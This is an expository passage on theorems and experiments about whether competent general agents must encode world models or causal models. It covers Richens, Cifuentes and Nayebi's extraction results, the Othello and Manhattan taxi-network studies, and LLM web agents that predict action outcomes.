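The goals in the proof are complicated, because "at most seven coffees in ten presses" covers hundreds of sequences. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. We can ask the robot to choose between a run of coffees and a run of failures. Three coffees in a row have a probability of .34, four have a probability of .24, and a single failure has a probability of .3, so the robot will prefer three coffees to one failure, and one failure to four coffees. These two choices imply that P lies between .68 and .72. With this kind of goal, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

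Richens and colleagues used a similar method to test the extraction. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The table shows the average error in the extracted probabilities.

| Depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
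|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .171 | .111 | .066 |
| 50 | .157 | .077 | .034 |
| 600 | .155 | .072 | .031 |

Longer goals helped much more when the agents had more experience. After 500 steps an agent knew little about its environment, so even very long goals couldn't reveal much. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents, but the method still worked because they did well on average.

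However, these agents had each learned an explicit model from their experience and planned with it. The experiment shows that the extraction algorithm can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

### When competence requires less

An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no probabilities. Suppose the left button gives coffee nine times in ten and the right button eight times in ten. A robot that wants coffee from its next press needs to know only that the left button is better, and it would make the same choice if the chances were two in ten and one in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on every goal of this kind does not constrain the value of any particular probability. The doctor on the new ward also makes one decision at a time, but the outsider can infer probabilities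 from her choices by repeatedly changing her environment.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents with a narrow range of goals. The original drinks robot, which always fetched coffee, was optimal for its one goal and did not need to know how often the soup machine jams. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

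Nayebi also uses an average failure rate instead of the failure rate on *every* goal, which is closer to how engineers measure performance, and allows agents that choose at random. The proof treats each pair of alternatives as a bet. Suppose one alternative succeeds with probability .75 and the other with .25. If the agent's success rate is 10 per cent below the best available, it must pick the worse alternative 15 per cent of the time. If the probabilities are .55 and .45, the same shortfall means it picks the worse one 55 per cent of the time. An agent's choices are therefore better evidence of what it knows when the two probabilities are further apart. By averaging over many bets, Nayebi still recovers approximate transition probabilities.

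Cifuentes also allows random choices, provided that δ is less than one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices carry no information.

Both theorems assume that the outsider can ask the agent as many questions as necessary and see exactly how it would respond. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the outsider would need for the 2024 theorem if each revealed only a single action.

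### When the agent can't see everything

Richens and colleagues left open the case where the agent sees only part of its environment. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities are still recoverable, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so a blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually press the button as often as the goal requires, though it may not realise that it has achieved the goal. The only decision that matters is its first step, and to make it the robot has to know how likely each alternative is.

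This result depends on the agent's goals referring to the real state of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and it observes nothing, it can perform perfectly without knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

Nayebi reaches a different conclusion by defining the agent's tasks in terms of observations. If several hidden states look alike, the agent's bets reflect a mixture of them. Two different environments can then produce the same bets on all goals of limited length, so an outsider can't recover the underlying probabilities. But the agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. For example, if two rooms look identical but only one has a working coffee machine, a robot must remember which door it came through.

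### How much of the causal structure is there

The 2025 theorem recovers the probability of each next state given a state and an action. Nayebi shows that these probabilities are interventional if the agent's choice of an action amounts to setting it from outside. For each state, they correspond to a map from options to outcomes like the one Cheryl could hold without a full causal model.

The model an agent needs to pursue goals in a familiar environment can leave out how the parts of a state influence each other. Suppose a robot's environment includes the temperature of a room and the reading on a thermometer, and the robot can open a window. To plan for any goal, it has to know how opening the window affects the two together, but not that the temperature determines the reading rather than the other way round. It would need to know that if somebody held a match to the thermometer, which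 is a change to the environment and so falls under the 2024 theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Neither theorem covers questions about what would have happened on a past occasion if something had been different. Nayebi proves that an agent can choose perfectly for every goal in the proof and still not encode what another action would have led to on the same occasion. The exception is an environment without chance, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where an agent that knows what each action leads to can replay an episode with a different action. An agent can therefore be as competent as the theorems require and still be unable to tell whether asbestos caused Ted's cancer.

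### From an extractable model to a model in use

Decision theorists already had ways to infer beliefs from choices, the best known being a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If a person's preferences satisfy certain rules of consistency, we can assign her probabilities and utilities such that she acts as if she were maximising expected utility. The probabilities fit her behaviour but may be inaccurate. Savage's method could recover Bob's false belief that the left tap runs hot. The 2025 theorem recovers true probabilities because it assumes that the agent reliably succeeds, whereas Savage's theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent. The 2025 theorem would not apply to Bob, because he isn't reliable at getting hot water.

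Richens and colleagues note that we could assign beliefs and desires to an agent that acts at random, although it needs no knowledge to do that. They also describe a version of their theorem that is closer to Savage's. If we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its *own* model, the same algorithm returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. This version, however, assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

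The 2025 theorem establishes that the policy determines the probabilities, but the agent need not use them when it chooses. An engineer could work out the best first step for every pair of alternatives in the proof and store the answers in a table. A robot could then look up its first step and follow a fixed routine. An outsider could compute the robot's success rate from the table, but the robot never would. If its owner asked for something that wasn't in the table, the robot couldn't work out the answer, even though the table contains enough information to do so.

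Such a table is feasible. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 pairs of alternatives for each, the robot would need 200,000 entries, which is a small file. But no table could list every goal of a given depth, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, according to Cifuentes. An agent that handled all of them would have to work out its answers from something much more compact, most obviously a model of the environment. This is a good reason to expect general agents to use models, but it relies on memory limits that are not part of the theorem.

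Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent might not use it for planning. Levine makes the same point about the 2024 theorem, which doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the causal model internally. Richens and colleagues still conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right if it means that a general agent must acquire the information. It doesn't rule out model-free *training*, since action values learned for enough different goals could contain the same information.

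We can test whether an agent uses a model by changing what seems to be the model inside it and seeing whether its choices change to match. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the game Othello. When the researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is strong evidence that the network used the representation. However, a representation of the current position is less than a model of what each move would lead to.

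Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test can be circular. If we assume that an agent will respond sensibly to changes in its representation, we have more or less assumed that it already has a causal model. The warning doesn't seem to affect the Othello result, where the researchers observed the response instead of assuming it. Looking inside an agent can also reveal knowledge that isn't evident from its behaviour. An agent that has an accurate model but makes planning mistakes may fail too many goals for the theorem to apply.

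### A taxi network that meets a detour

Trained networks can also look competent without meeting the conditions of either theorem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. When given a start and a destination, a network trained on the shortest routes almost always produced a valid route.

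The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, there was a 1 per cent chance that they would replace the network's choice with another legal turn, and the network continued from there. The share of valid routes fell to about two thirds. They also reconstructed a street map from the network's directions. It contained many streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others.

A detour takes the network where one of its rejected turns leads. On the usual routes, it could predict the next turn without representing where the other turns led, so its good performance there was not evidence of an accurate map. Networks trained on random walks through the city performed much better on detours. Their training data included turns that a sensible driver would not make, so it showed where those turns led.

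The result is compatible with the 2025 theorem, which requires the agent to do well on a wide range of goals from wherever it finds itself. The taxi network met a weaker standard, since it only had to continue journeys that had gone normally so far. People who infer a world model from good test results need to check that the tests include situations the agent would normally avoid.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network relies on the structure that generated its data when it learns a new task. They trained one on planetary orbits simulated with Newton's law of gravitation, and it learned to predict the planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formula was nothing like Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems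 to another. The network had apparently learned rules that predicted orbits well but didn't carry over to forces.

This matters when an agent considers an option unlike those it has seen. Someone who knows the law of gravitation can work out what would happen if a planet were twice as heavy. A network that has learned only the typical shapes of orbits may have no basis for an answer, even if it forecasts ordinary orbits accurately.

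### Language models that predict before they act

A language model acting as an agent, for example on websites, can choose its next action directly, or it can first predict what each candidate action would lead to. Some designers make the prediction a separate step, which lets them remove it and see whether the choices get worse.

Yu Gu and colleagues did this in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). Their agent used GPT-4o to describe the likely result of each promising click, scored those results, and took the action with the best score. On shopping, forum and classified-advertisement websites, it completed about a third more tasks than GPT-4o did when choosing actions directly. An agent that tried different clicks and went back when they failed did slightly better. But trying things out is slow, and some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo, so the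 agent can compare them safely only by predicting their results.

The improvement shows that the predictions led the agent to make better choices, which neither extraction theorem can show. But the predictions may not have rested on causal knowledge. A model may have learned that a confirmation page usually follows a click on "buy" without representing what makes the page appear, and this would be enough on most websites.

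*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that separates these possibilities. It compares several kinds of agent in tasks that include calling software tools, acting in a simulated world through language, and controlling artificial causal systems:

| Agent | What it has to predict with |
|---|---|
| No world model | Nothing beyond its usual way of choosing |
| Sequence predictor | Records of what followed what |
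| Discovered causal model | Causal links inferred from the results of interventions |
| True causal model | The correct causal structure, supplied by the researchers |

If the sequence predictor beats the agent with no world model, prediction helps. If the agent with discovered causal links beats the sequence predictor, causal information helps beyond prediction alone. If the agent with discovered links does badly but the agent with the true structure does well, the problem is finding the links. If both do badly, the agents may be unable to use even a correct causal model.
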